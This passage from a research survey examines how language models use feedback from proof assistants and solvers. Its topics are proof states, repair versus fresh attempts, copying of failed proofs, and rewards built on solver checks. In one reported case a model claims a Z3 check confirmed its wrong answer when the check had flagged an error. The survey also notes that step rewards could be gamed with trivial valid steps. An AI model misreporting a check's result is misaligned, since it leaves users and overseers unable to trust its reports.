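Zhou and Li also extended the operators to 220 and applied the system to Lean-Workbook, a public library of mathematics problems. Of 132,378 readable problems, 48,106 fitted the system's operators, and the researchers produced a chain and a proof to check for 3,536. Lean accepted 2,132 of these proofs, which is 60% of those checked and 1.6% of the readable problems. Some of the chains came from reference solutions instead of the model. In one group of 1,525 problems, Lean accepted 672 proofs built from the reference chains. The model's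 own chains could be turned into proofs for 623 problems, and Lean accepted 281 of them.

SCOPE did far better than two larger provers on the 218 problems. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, with 7 billion parameters, proved 18, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B proved none. But the researchers compressed both models to save memory, took only one answer per problem from each, and gave them no engine or compiler. Zhou and Li don't treat the comparison as a ranking of the models' reasoning.

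Other results suggest that the setup held the larger models back. *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* (2024) reports that its model proves 50% of the test problems in miniF2F, a set of competition problems, with 32 attempts at each. In *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, Li and Li (2026) selected 137 difficult miniF2F problems, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B proved 34 of them with four attempts at each, although 30 of the 137 used notation that their version of Lean couldn't read. In the SCOPE study, the same model proved none of 500 problems from Lean-Workbook. A prover that can solve 34 of those miniF2F problems should prove at least a few of the Lean-Workbook problems, so the compression or the prompting probably hurt its performance.

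In a control that bears directly on state feedback, Zhou and Li added the information that SCOPE's engine provides, as text, to the prompt of the larger V1.5 model. Three versions of this text led to 18, 14 and 13 accepted proofs, compared with 18 without it. The differences are small enough to be noise, but there is no sign of a benefit.

There are several possible reasons. The larger model wrote its whole proof in one pass, so the state couldn't change in response to its steps. It was also unfamiliar with the format, because its developers had trained it on Lean's own proof states, inserted as comments at the matching points of a proof, while SCOPE's small model had learned from the engine's states. Models also don't always follow facts stated plainly in their prompts. *EnvSimBench* (2026) tests models on simulating software, and one of its prompts gave a task's status as "in progress".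 When asked to simulate marking the task as complete, one model answered that it was already completed. On the same test item, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview invented a different obstacle, an unmet dependency.

### State feedback and verdict feedback

SCOPE never corrects a rejected step. If the model had picked 2(w − 2)² as its second square in the worked proof, a term in w would have been left over. The engine would have rejected the operation and the problem would have counted as failed, with no message to the model and no second try. The loop is closed in that the model sees the engine's result before choosing its next step, but it never gets feedback it could use to fix a mistake.

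A verdict lets the program discard a mistake or return it for repair, but doesn't change how often the model makes one. State feedback lowers the error rate because the model has less to work out before it chooses a step. In SCOPE, the share of problems with a wrong last step fell from 46% to 12% without any redrawing.

With state feedback alone, any remaining mistake is final. Adding a verdict would have been very effective here, because there are only three ways to close a sum-of-squares proof and the model's errors were all confusions among them. A program that tried each closing in turn and kept the one Lean accepted would have solved each of the 218 problems in at most three tries, even with the old state. So the experiment is good evidence that a missing state causes errors, but not that state feedback works better than verdicts. That comparison would be more informative in a domain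 with too many possible next steps to try them all.

AlphaGeometry2, Google DeepMind's system for olympiad geometry, works in such a domain. A symbolic engine deduces facts from a diagram, and when it gets stuck, a language model proposes extra points to add, such as the midpoint of a side. In the first AlphaGeometry, the model saw only the problem statement. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025) describes adding three groups of facts to the model's input: those the engine can deduce from the premises, those it could also deduce if the goal were true, and those that hold when measured in the diagram. SCOPE's state has no equivalent of the second group, which shows the model what would follow from the goal. AlphaGeometry2 solved 42 of 50 olympiad problems, compared with 27 for its predecessor, but the engine, the model and the search method all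 improved at the same time, and the paper doesn't measure how much the added facts contributed.

Proof assistants can return a verdict and a state together, which makes the effect of the state easier to isolate. When Rocq rejects a proof script from the command line, it typically reports an error, such as a failure to find a matching term, without showing the goal or assumptions at that point. *RAIN* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026, not the Zhou and Li who worked on SCOPE) presents an agent that recovers this information by inserting a query just before the failing command and running Rocq again. The agent then gives the model the goals and assumptions along with the error.

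In a test on 100 theorems from open-source Rocq projects, with ten attempts at each, 90.9% of attempts succeeded when the model saw the state, compared with 88.0% when it saw only the errors. The full system scored 89.8% in another set of runs, so the 2.9-point gain is modest. The savings were clearer. On theorems that both versions could prove, the version with the state cost 13% less and took 27% less time.

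Showing the state seems to have had a small effect in DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 too. Its search method cuts a failed proof at the first error, keeps the part that Lean accepted, and has the model continue from there with Lean's proof state inserted as a comment. With 3,200 generations per problem, this search proved 55.0% of the miniF2F test problems, compared with 54.9% for writing complete proofs from scratch. With 102,400 generations, the rates were 62.7% and 60.2%. These differences include the benefit of keeping accepted steps, so the benefit of the state alone may be even smaller.

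Sometimes the verdict contains the state. When a Lean proof is unfinished but has no invalid step, the error message lists the remaining goals. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) calls these "unsolved goals" errors the most informative kind. Among several versions of an agent built on Claude Opus 4.5, the better ones had a larger share of such errors. This doesn't show that the messages caused the success, because Lean reports unsolved goals only when the rest of the proof has no invalid step, and better agents write more proofs like that.

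In *ShannonProver*, Ma, Tsai and colleagues (2026) asked what a model gains from a more detailed description of a state it can already see. They worked in EasyCrypt, a proof assistant for cryptography. Their baseline agent, which used Anthropic's Opus 4.8, submitted one tactic at a time and received the new goal or the error message. The full system also analysed each goal and listed the existing lemmas that fitted it, with their arguments filled in. In one case the agent had chosen the right lemma, but EasyCrypt rejected the command because it couldn't infer an argument. The full system found the argument by comparing the lemma with the current goal, so the agent didn't have to search the project files for it.

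On the lemmas that both agents proved, EasyCrypt rejected about the same share of each agent's tactics. The better-informed agent spent a much smaller share of its budget on runs of rejected tactics, because it recovered from its mistakes faster. SCOPE's current state prevented mistakes, probably because it almost dictated the next choice, whereas a goal in a cryptographic proof leaves many choices open. On lemmas that require the agent to invent an invariant, the better-informed agent had more of its tactics rejected, because it tried stronger invariants. The baseline agent more often settled for a weak invariant that EasyCrypt accepted at once but that made the rest of the proof harder.

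## Should a rejected step be repaired or drawn again?

When a checker rejects a step, the program can send it back to a model with the error message and ask for a repair, or discard it and draw a new one. In the graph-colouring experiments, guessing without feedback worked as well as using detailed feedback. A proof assistant's messages are usually more specific, so repair is more likely to work there.

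### Counting the extra attempts

A repair loop gets more attempts than a single pass, so a higher score doesn't show that the model used the solver's messages. Olausson, Inala and colleagues argued in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023) that repair should be compared with the same model using the same budget for fresh attempts.

Whether repair appears to help can depend on what it is compared with. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, tested small code models on 378 short programming tasks. A model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 56.6% at the first attempt and 68.8% after up to eight repairs with test output. But when it received the original prompt again up to eight times, with no mention of the failure, it solved 74.9% and wrote half as much text as it did with repair.

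*Baldur* (2023), an early study of repair in Isabelle, trained one model to write proofs and another to repair them. One proof plus one repair solved 24.9% of 6,336 theorems, 4.2 percentage points more than the proof alone, but used two attempts instead of one. With three attempts per theorem, a proof followed by two repairs solved 26.2% and three fresh proofs solved 25.4%. A repair model trained without the error messages did no better than fresh proofs with the same number of attempts, so the small advantage came from the messages.

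Repairing and redrawing a step the same number of times can take different amounts of time. A repair prompt is longer than the original because it includes the failed attempt and the solver's message, and the repair model may be slower than the model that wrote the step. Comparing the two methods at equal running time accounts for both differences.

### Repair inside a proof search

Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), in *Fix, Not Just Resample*, added repair to a program that searches for Lean proofs one tactic at a time. The program draws K tactics at each proof state and may repair each rejected one up to R times.

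1. The program takes the most promising proof state from a queue. At the start, the queue holds only the theorem.
2. A retriever looks up lemmas that might help, and a small model, the tactic generator, proposes K tactics.
3. Lean runs each tactic. If the tactic finishes the proof, the search ends. If Lean accepts it but goals remain, the new state joins the queue.
4. If Lean rejects the tactic, a larger model receives the proof state, the tactic and the error message, and writes a replacement. Lean runs the replacement from the same state. The program allows at most R repairs per tactic.
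5. The program goes back to the queue, and stops when the queue is empty or 600 seconds have passed.

In the paper's made-up example, the goal is n + 0 = n. The generator's tactic would swap the two terms of the sum, and the repair model replaces it with the rule that adding zero changes nothing.

Lean checks at most K × (1 + R) tactics at each state, which is 32 when K is 8 and R is 3. With R = 0, the program draws tactics without repairing them. Deng and colleagues ran every combination on 1,990 theorems from LeanDojo, a benchmark built from Lean's mathematical library.

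| Tactics drawn per state (K) | No repair | One repair | Three repairs | Mean time, no repair | Mean time, one repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1% | 9.0% | 9.4% | 30 s | 30 s |
| 3 | 20.9% | 23.8% | 24.3% | 55 s | 84 s |
| 5 | 29.9% | 33.5% | 34.0% | 116 s | 192 s |
| 8 | 34.8% | 38.7% | 38.8% | 201 s | 367 s |

Repair raised the score at every K, and the first repair produced 84% to 96% of the theorems that three repairs added. At K = 8, one repair added 77 theorems. Two further repairs added only three more theorems and raised the mean time from 367 to 486 seconds.

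Olausson and colleagues found a similar pattern when GPT-4 wrote whole programs. Ten drafts with one repair each solved 1.05 times as many problems as 20 fresh programs, while two drafts with ten repairs each solved 0.97 times as many as 22 fresh programs. More drafts make it more likely that at least one is close enough to a working program for a single repair to fix it.

### The comparison at equal time

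The rows of the table favour repair because the repairing prover ran for longer. Deng and colleagues therefore also counted the theorems that each version had solved within a given number of seconds. At K = 8, one repair was ahead by 0.6 points at 100 seconds and by 2.8 points at 600. Drawing did better only with about 50 seconds per theorem, when the slower repair model delayed some proofs past the limit. (The table's gain at K = 8 is 3.9 points, not 2.8, perhaps because some searches overran 600 seconds.)

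This comparison is at equal time, but only between provers with the same K. A prover with a small K can't use all of its time, because the generator always proposes the same tactics for the same state and the search ends once the queue is empty. At K = 1 that happened after 30 seconds on average. The best use of the remaining time would have been a larger K.

Every version had the same limit of 600 seconds, so we can also compare across rows. K = 3 without repair beat K = 1 with three repairs by 11.5 points, K = 5 without repair beat K = 3 with three repairs by 5.6 points, and K = 8 without repair beat K = 5 with three repairs by 0.8 points. Up to K = 8, drawing more tactics was the better use of extra time, but its lead had almost vanished. The best result, 38.8%, came from K = 8 with repair. It should be compared with a prover that draws 12 or 16 tactics and repairs none, which Deng and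 colleagues didn't test.

Their results therefore support adding one repair to a prover that already draws many tactics, but they don't show that a prover with little time should repair a tactic instead of drawing another.

The gain was larger on Lean Workbook, the library of competition-style problems. Deng and colleagues removed the lemma retriever, which weakened the generator, and set K to 5. On 98 validation theorems, the score rose from 21.4% without repair to 39.8% with one repair and 42.9% with two. On 89 test theorems, it rose from 19.1% to 30.3% and then 31.5%. Every theorem solved without repair was also solved with it. Deng and colleagues didn't compare drawing and repairing at equal time here, and any method has a lot of room to improve a generator that draws only five tactics without a retriever.

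### What the repair model could fix

In the run with K = 8 and one repair, Lean rejected 89,634 of the generator's tactics, and the repair model turned 5,543 of them (6.2%) into tactics that Lean accepted.

| Why Lean rejected the tactic | Rejected | Repaired | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplification made no progress | 10,110 | 1,476 | 14.6% |
| A lemma or term didn't fit the goal | 1,600 | 212 | 13.2% |
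| Two sides weren't equal by definition | 8,847 | 976 | 11.0% |
| Unknown name | 7,164 | 386 | 5.4% |
| Rewriting failed | 16,141 | 760 | 4.7% |
| Type mismatch | 17,839 | 328 | 1.8% |
| Goals left open, or out of time | 2,391 | 20 | 0.8% |
| Everything else | 25,542 | 1,385 | 5.4% |

The model did best where a small edit could help, such as replacing a simplification tactic with a related one. Type mismatches are harder to repair. In Lean, each statement is a type and a proof of it is a term of that type, so a mismatch often means that the tactic supplied a proof of some other statement. The repair model then needs a different lemma or plan, which the error message doesn't provide. Second and third repairs also added little because a small edit can't fix most of the errors that remain after the first.

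Deng and colleagues attribute the gain almost entirely to these shallow failures. By count, the top three rows account for 48% of the repaired tactics, so the claim is somewhat too strong. The table also counts tactics, not theorems. The same run solved 83 theorems that the prover without repair had missed, which is one for every 67 repaired tactics. (It also lost six, because repairs used up the time.)

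### APRIL, a collection of broken proofs

The repair model learned from APRIL, a set of 260,125 failed Lean proofs that Wang, Chess and colleagues (2026) describe in *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback*. Public libraries hold finished proofs and almost no failed ones, so they worked backwards from 39,492 correct proofs and broke them in four ways:

- They replaced a theorem used in the proof with a similar one (60% of the examples).
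- They replaced one to three tactics with related ones (24%).
- They removed one line and had a language model, DeepSeek-V3, fill it in (7%).
- They removed the end of the proof, up to half of it, and had DeepSeek-V3 write a new one (10%).

They kept only the versions that Lean rejected. Each example pairs the broken proof with Lean's error message, the proof state at the error, the correct proof and a short explanation in English. They had first asked a language model to introduce an interesting error, but it kept making the same few superficial changes.

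They then trained models on this set and gave each one attempt at 1,835 broken proofs from other theorems. Qwen3-4B, a small general model, repaired 1.1% before training and 27.4% after it. It reached 31.2% when they trained it to write only the repair and not the explanation, and Deng and colleagues used this version. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, a specialized prover eight times as large, repaired 26.8% without the training.

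Most of the improvement was on the swapped theorems and tactics. For the 8-billion-parameter Goedel-Prover, training raised the repair rate from 12.7% to 36.8% on swapped theorems and from 19.6% to 41.7% on swapped tactics. The rate hardly changed on the errors that DeepSeek-V3 wrote, moving from 20.0% to 18.5% for single lines and from 19.4% to 20.8% for longer passages. The trained models may have partly learned to recognize and undo the kinds of swap that Wang and colleagues made.

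That would help explain why the same model repaired 31.2% of these proofs but only 6.2% of the rejected tactics in the search. Every proof in APRIL was made by slightly changing a correct one, so a small change can fix it. A tactic that a generator proposes during a search may not be a small change away from any correct one. The model had also trained on whole proofs rather than the single tactics it was given in the search.

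The second benchmark may also overlap with the training data. Deng and colleagues chose the LeanDojo theorems to avoid this, but mention no such precaution for Lean Workbook, which is one of APRIL's sources. The training set contains 9,159 of Lean Workbook's more than 130,000 theorems, so we would expect a random sample of 187 to include about 13 that the model had trained on. Repair added 32 proofs across the two splits, so overlap could account for some of the gain but probably not most of it.

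### Models that copy their own failed proofs

In the search, one model wrote the tactic and another repaired it. More often a single model does both, and rereading its own failed attempt can make its next one worse. Li and Li tested this by holding a failed Lean proof fixed and varying what else the prompt contained. They used Qwen3.6-27B, a general model, with long reasoning turned off, and the specialized DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B. Each model made four new attempts at each of its difficult competition problems.

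| What the prompt contained besides the theorem | Qwen solved (of 167) | DeepSeek-Prover solved (of 137) |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to write a correct proof | 45 | 34 |
| The same, plus the model's failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| The same, plus the failed proof and its error message | 40 | 12 |
| The same, plus the failed proof and an error message from another problem | 27 | 12 |
| The same, plus the error message without the failed proof | 41 | 30 |
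| The same, plus a failed proof of another theorem | 42 | 33 |

(All but the first prompt also contained a notice that an earlier attempt had failed.)

The harm came from showing the model its failed proof. When the prompt included that proof but no error message, 60.8% of DeepSeek-Prover's new attempts and 16.6% of Qwen's were exact copies of it. A failed proof of another theorem had no such effect, so the longer prompt doesn't explain it. Verma found similar copying in code models, where between 33% and 68% of retries with the failed program in the prompt were nearly identical to it.

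The correct error message recovered most of Qwen's loss, and a message from another problem recovered much less, so Qwen did use the content. But most of the recovery came from 50 problems where the failed proof used Lean 3 syntax, which Lean 4 rejects. On those problems, the message raised the number solved from 8 to 25. Even with the correct message, neither model did better than with a fresh start.

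Li and Li also let the loop run for up to 64 attempts on 11 problems per model, keeping earlier failures in the prompt. Qwen succeeded in 44.5% of its runs with repair and 62.8% with fresh attempts, while DeepSeek-Prover succeeded in 24.5% and 75.3%. With so few problems, Qwen's difference could be due to chance, but DeepSeek-Prover's is too large. Repair compares even worse when tokens are counted, because the models read more than 9,000 tokens for each repair attempt and fewer than 150 for each fresh one. The one exception was that Qwen did equally well with both methods at 20,000 tokens when Li and Li counted only the text it wrote.

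### An agent that gains from many rounds

*A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* reports the opposite result with stronger models. Its agent writes a whole Lean proof, receives Lean's errors, and revises the proof. The researchers added the agent's components one at a time, testing with Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 problems from PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems. Revision produced the largest gain. Drawing twenty independent proofs per problem solved only about 5% of the problems with any of the models they tested, and further draws added little.

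This is probably because, under the product law, redrawing a long, hard proof from scratch mostly produces more failures, while revision lets the agent keep the parts that work. In Deng and colleagues' search, both methods kept the accepted tactics, so repair had less of an advantage over drawing again.

Additional rounds still brought diminishing returns. The simplest agent saw only its last attempt and tended to repeat old mistakes. A memory of earlier failures helped, and short notes the agent wrote for itself worked better than the full text of its last five attempts. With the notes, it proved 7% more theorems at 20% lower cost. This may be because notes can record the lesson of a failure without including the failed proof, which leaves less to copy. That would fit the copying that Li and Li measured, but nobody has tested the explanation directly.

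The final agent combined notes, search tools and up to 50 rounds. It solved about 40% of all PutnamBench problems within a million tokens each, and 54.7% within 4.2 million. Raising Opus's limit on reasoning before each proof from 10,000 to 32,000 tokens helped as much as doubling the number of rounds, and cost less.

### Do stronger models change the answer?

Several comparisons suggest that repair improves relative to redrawing as models get better. In Verma's tests, the harm from rereading a failed program shrank as first attempts improved, from 13.8 points for a model that solved 20% of tasks at the first attempt to 1.9 points for one that solved 71%. Verma argues that a good model's failed program is closer to a correct one, so copying most of it does less damage. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) tested seven models from Meta, Alibaba and Google and also found that repair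 compared better with redrawing for the more capable ones. Two rounds of repair brought 76% to 95% of the gain. The models repaired undefined names about 77% of the time but wrong outputs only about 45%, which resembles the split between shallow and deeper failures in Lean.

The trend isn't reliable for every task. In *Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean*, Klingner, Bladek and colleagues (2026) had 14 models either write 32 independent proofs or write one proof and revise it up to 31 times. They used 50 competition problems from miniF2F and 50 theorems from miniCTX, which come with the definitions and lemmas of real Lean projects. The table shows how many points revision gained or lost compared with independent proofs.

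| Model | miniF2F | miniCTX |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +8 | +22 |
| GPT-5.4 | +8 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +6 | −8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +20 | −24 |
| Average of all 14 | +7.7 | −1.4 |

Each problem is worth two points, and Klingner and colleagues ran the revision loop only once per problem, so much of the variation may be chance. Opus 4.7 gained 22 points, or 11 problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro was about as strong overall but lost four on the same set, so strength alone doesn't determine whether a model gains from revision. Both methods had the same number of attempts, and revision cost slightly more.

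None of these studies tested the models released in the autumn of 2026. The nearest evidence is the study of program equivalence. In that study, Opus-5.5 did better by revising its proofs than it could have done with three fresh ones, though revision also gave it extra tries at the format. GPT-6.1-Sol failed too rarely at first for a comparison. A useful test of current models would need problems they usually fail and as much time for fresh attempts as for repairs.

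## Can a model be trained to use the solver's answers?

Whether a model benefits from error messages depends partly on its training. Specialized provers learn from finished, correct proofs, and Wang and colleagues point out that public collections of Lean proofs contain almost nothing else. The provers' training data therefore includes hardly any failed proofs followed by an error message and a correction, so a prompt containing an error message is unlike most of the text they were trained on.

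Gupta, Limperg and Ghai, in *Tool-Assisted Multi-Turn Theorem Proving with LLMs*, gave models either eight independent attempts at each miniF2F problem or eight attempts in a row with Lean's errors in the prompt. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved many problems at the first attempt but very few after that, and it often responded to error messages with incoherent text instead of valid Lean. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general model, was much weaker at Lean but solved considerably more problems with the error messages than with independent attempts. Asking for an outline first made little difference to any model.

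Researchers have tried two remedies. One is to train the model on transcripts that alternate attempts, checks and corrections, so that it learns to imitate good responses to a checker. The other is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own attempts and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. The checker's verdicts can supply the reward.

### Transcripts of unfinished and broken proofs

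Gupta and colleagues made their transcripts from finished proofs. They started with about 120,000 correct proofs by Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, of which about 75,000 contained several intermediate lemmas. The first turn of each transcript states the lemmas, with `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, in place of their proofs. Each later turn replaces a few placeholders with proofs until none are left. A language model then wrote the reasoning that connects the turns.

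They added about 27,000 transcripts that contain mistakes. About 13,000 pair a failed proof with a correct proof of the same theorem, 2,000 begin with a faulty outline, and 12,000 contain an error that a language model inserted into a correct proof. Lean's real error message comes between the mistake and the correction.

One of their examples shows the trained model proving that y = 10 if √(19 + 3y) = 7. It first wrote an outline with three lemmas: 19 + 3y = 49, 3y = 30 and y = 10. Lean reported no errors and three gaps. The model then filled the gaps, but it used a lemma called `Real.sqrt_sq_eq_iff`, which doesn't exist. When Lean reported the unknown name, the model replaced it with `Real.sq_sqrt` and changed almost nothing else.

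They trained Qwen3-8B, a small general model, in phases and gave each version up to eight turns per problem.

| Version | miniF2F problems solved |
|---|---|
| Before training | 6% |
| Trained on whole proofs | 38.9% |
| Also trained on transcripts, including corrections | 50.4% |
| The same, but shown only its latest attempt and errors | 58.6% |

The version trained on whole proofs solved few additional problems after its first turn, and did better with eight independent attempts than with eight turns. The final version, which saw only its latest attempt, solved more problems in eight turns than the other versions did in 32 independent attempts. Four parallel runs of eight turns reached 68.9%. The gain from hiding older attempts is consistent with the copying that Li and Li measured, since a shorter history contains fewer failed proofs to copy.

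The comparison with whole-proof training isn't entirely fair, because each version continued from the previous one and so had trained for longer. But training on corrections does seem to have taught the model to fix errors. The version trained on them solved substantially more problems by fixing a real error (rather than filling in a placeholder) than the version whose training transcripts were all correct. Gupta and colleagues didn't use reinforcement learning, so the experiment doesn't compare training on transcripts with training on a whole-proof reward.

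### Checks inside ordinary reasoning

Cao and colleagues used both remedies on questions in mathematics, logic and science. In their training data, a step in plain language is followed by a Python script that tests or calculates something, often with Z3 or the algebra library SymPy, and then by the script's output. They built the data in four stages:

1. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, writes four chains of thought for each question. GPT-4o judges the answers, and only chains with right answers continue.
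2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 splits each chain into modules, writes a script for each one and predicts its output.
3. A program runs the script. If the output matches the prediction, the step enters the training data unchanged.
4. If the output differs, a model judges whether the difference is trivial, such as rounding or capital letters. If so, a model rewrites the step to fit the real output. If not, the researchers discard it.

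In a sample of 9,162 chains, every output matched the model's prediction in 5,456, and another 2,306 had only trivial differences, so about 85% passed the filter. The filter catches scripts that crash or give unexpected results, but it doesn't establish that a script tests the claim in the text, because the same model wrote the script and predicted its output.

Cao and colleagues trained on 14,117 of these chains, and their formula for this stage also trains the model to predict the solver's output. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) puts Lean's feedback inside the chain of thought but leaves that feedback out of the training signal. Leaving it out is probably safer, since the model needs to learn to respond to the checker's verdict rather than predict it.

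For reinforcement learning they used 3,525 harder questions, which DeepSeek-R1 had answered correctly less than half of the time. The reward ranks the possible outcomes in a fixed order:

- The largest penalty is for a response that repeats itself endlessly, runs out of time or calls the solver more than six times.
- A smaller penalty is for a response with a broken format, such as one without an answer that a program can extract.
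- Any other response gets 3 points for a right answer or loses 3 for a wrong one, plus up to 1 point for correct use of the format.

To limit the work, the program allows at most four rounds of checking per response, and the reward falls at the fourth call. Most problems in the training data needed no more than four checks. Even so, running the checks roughly doubled the time reinforcement learning took.

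The paper describes this method as penalizing logical errors, but the reward doesn't depend on the solver's verdicts, so a response with a disproved step and a right answer can score as high as one with no errors. Other projects do reward the formal work. *SAT-RL* (2026), for example, gives a small reward for a solver call that runs, then uses Z3 to test whether the model's formula is equivalent to a reference formalization.

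### What the checks added

Cao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the same questions with and without the scripts. The table shows average accuracy on six benchmarks, two each in logic, mathematics and general reasoning. The untrained model scored 30.0%.

| Training | Plain reasoning | Reasoning with checks |
|---|---|---|
| On example chains | 36.3% | 49.8% |
| On example chains, then reinforcement learning | 37.0% | 51.9% |

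Most of the gain came from training on the examples. Reinforcement learning added 2.1 points with checks and 0.7 without. A 14-billion-parameter model trained with checks scored 55.7% after training on the examples and 58.6% after reinforcement learning, but the study includes no plain-reasoning model of that size to compare it with.

The 13.5-point gap between 36.3% and 49.8% probably overstates how much checking helps, because the model trained on plain reasoning chains was weak. Its 36.3% average was below the 43.7% of the instruction-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B. On MATH-500, training on plain chains lowered the score from 60.2% to 56.6%, while the instruction-trained version scored 75.0%.

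The scripts also let the model calculate, which helps even when it doesn't check any logic. SimpleTIR, a 7B model trained to solve mathematics problems with Python, averaged 49.4%, only 2.5 points below the best 7B model with checks. It did better on the 2024 AIME competition (41.0% against 20.8%) and worse on KOR-Bench, a set of logic problems (37.0% against 51.0%). This suggests the solver is most useful for logic, though SimpleTIR's focus on mathematics could also explain the difference.

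### How often was the models' logic wrong?

The same paper reports the audit that disproved 39.3% of the steps in chains with right answers and 52.4% in chains with wrong ones. It doesn't explain how the researchers translated the steps or how often the translations were accurate. A solver can reject a valid step if the translation has a wrong symbol or leaves out something a reader would take for granted, such as the rule about ages that VeriCoT had to add.

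The 39.3% figure for chains with right answers is hard to believe. If that share of their steps were invalid and the errors were independent, fewer than 2% of eight-step chains in this group would have only valid steps. The 13-point difference between the two groups is probably better evidence than either figure alone, because bad translations should raise both. But chains that end in wrong answers may come from harder questions, which may also be harder to translate.

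### When every step needs a check

In an early version of the training data, every module had to end with a verdict of "proved" or "disproved". This made the model worse at mathematics. Instead of calculating a sum, it wrote down a result and had Z3 confirm that A + B equals C, which is useful only if the model has already found the right C.

One question from MATH-500 asks for the smallest positive cube that is the sum of three consecutive integers. The answer is 27, which is 8 + 9 + 10, and can be found by testing 1, 8 and 27 in turn. The model correctly worked out that such a sum is always a multiple of 3, but then wrongly claimed that a cube divisible by 3 must be three times another cube, and arrived at 81. It wrote a Z3 script with a constraint mostly unrelated to the question. The script printed that the reasoning contained an error, but the model wrote in its final answer that the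 check had confirmed 81.

Cao and colleagues then made the checks optional. They told the model to use ordinary code for calculations and Z3 only for general claims, such as an identity that must hold for all values. Mathematics scores rose substantially, and the model kept its ability in logic. The theory of check spacing already gave one reason not to check every step, since each check takes work. This result adds another reason, which is that a required check can replace the step that would have found the answer.

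### Rewarding whole proofs

Most reinforcement learning for provers uses a single verdict on each finished proof. In a common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several proofs of the same theorem. Each proof gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes the tokens in proofs with a positive advantage more likely and the tokens in proofs with a negative advantage less likely.

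Suppose the reward is 1 for a proof that Lean accepts and 0 otherwise, and one of four proofs passes. The accepted proof gets an advantage of about +1.7 and the others about −0.6. Every token in a rejected proof gets the same −0.6, even if 19 of its 20 tactics were valid. If all four proofs fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the theorem.

One way to avoid such empty groups is to choose the theorems carefully. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) trains a prover on transcripts and then by reinforcement learning with Lean. It drops theorems that the model has already proved more than three times and theorems that the model couldn't prove with any prompt. Another way is to use the information Lean provides about each tactic.

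### Rewarding each tactic

In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Kim and Yun (2026) keep the whole-proof reward and add a score for every tactic. Each tactic in an accepted proof scores 1. In a rejected proof, each tactic before the first error scores −0.05, and the faulty tactic and all later ones score −0.10. They subtract the group's average success rate from each score and add the result to the advantage of the tactic's first token, which usually names the tactic and so determines what happens next.

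When one of four proofs succeeds, each tactic in the accepted proof gets an added advantage of +0.75. In a rejected proof, tactics before the first error get −0.30, and those from the error on get −0.35. The method therefore penalizes valid steps in a failed proof almost as much as invalid ones. When all four proofs fail, the model can learn only from the small difference between −0.05 and −0.10.

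The researchers trained two 7-billion-parameter provers on 10,000 theorems and gave them 64 attempts at each test problem. ProofNet is a set of undergraduate theorems.

| Reward | STP-Lean, miniF2F | STP-Lean, ProofNet | DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, miniF2F | DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, ProofNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 56.7% | 19.1% | 57.2% | 17.7% |
| Whole proof only | 57.9% | 19.0% | 57.4% | 17.6% |
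| Tactics only | 56.8% | 17.9% | 57.8% | 17.6% |
| Both | 59.2% | 19.0% | 57.8% | 18.5% |

The combined reward did at least as well as the whole-proof reward in every column, but the largest gain was 1.3 points. That is about three of miniF2F's 244 test problems, and repeated measurements typically varied by about half a point.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from locating the error. In one variation, every tactic in a rejected proof had the same penalty, so the reward did not indicate where the proof had gone wrong. STP-Lean still scored 58.7% on miniF2F, so more than half of the gain there may have come from putting extra weight on the first token of each tactic. On ProofNet, though, the same change lowered the score from 19.0% to 18.1%.

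### Looking one step ahead

Rajaee, Pratik and colleagues (2025), in *Local Look-Ahead Guidance via Verifier-in-the-Loop for Automated Theorem Proving*, don't wait for a finished proof at all. Their starting point was ReProver, a model trained on human proofs to suggest the next tactic. At each proof state in the training set, the model proposes eight tactics and Lean runs each one for a single step. A rejected tactic earns 0. An accepted tactic earns

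2 ln(1 + e^(x/2))

where x is the number of open goals before the tactic minus the number after it. A tactic that closes one goal earns 1.95, one that leaves the number unchanged earns 1.39, and one that splits a goal in two earns 0.95. This can penalize good moves. Starting a proof by induction, for instance, turns one goal into two, so it earns less than a pointless rewriting of the goal.

Training raised the share of the model's top eight tactics that Lean accepted from 40.8% to 51.0%, and cut the share of proof states with no valid suggestion from 12.7% to 7.4%. But the share of LeanDojo test theorems the model proved rose only from 52.76% to 53.21%. More noticeably, it proved the same number of theorems in up to 20% less time. When ReProver could finish a theorem in one step, the trained model almost always could too, but it failed more often on longer proofs, as one might expect when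 the reward depends only on the next step.

They also tried a reward for validity alone, using a method that trains on pairs of accepted and rejected tactics. The share of tactics that Lean accepted rose to 44.8%, but the model proved fewer theorems than before, about 51% at best. They suspect that it learned an accidental link between a tactic's length and its validity. Both the reward and the training method changed, so the experiment doesn't isolate the value of counting goals.

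The comparisons don't include the same model trained with a whole-proof reward, so we can't tell whether it learns more from the one-step reward. The clearest advantage of the one-step reward is that the model can earn it without first writing a complete proof.

Researchers have designed step rewards for ordinary logic problems too. In *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026), the model writes each step with a formal conclusion, the rule it used, and a list of fewer than five premises or earlier steps it depends on. The chain earns the full reward only if every step passes. The checker runs after the model has finished, so it doesn't slow the writing. A model could earn such a reward with valid but trivial steps, so the reward in *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) favours steps that are valid, aren't true by form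 alone, and add something to the steps already accepted. The reward also depends on whether the chain is consistent with the final answer.

### Replacing some checks with a learned model

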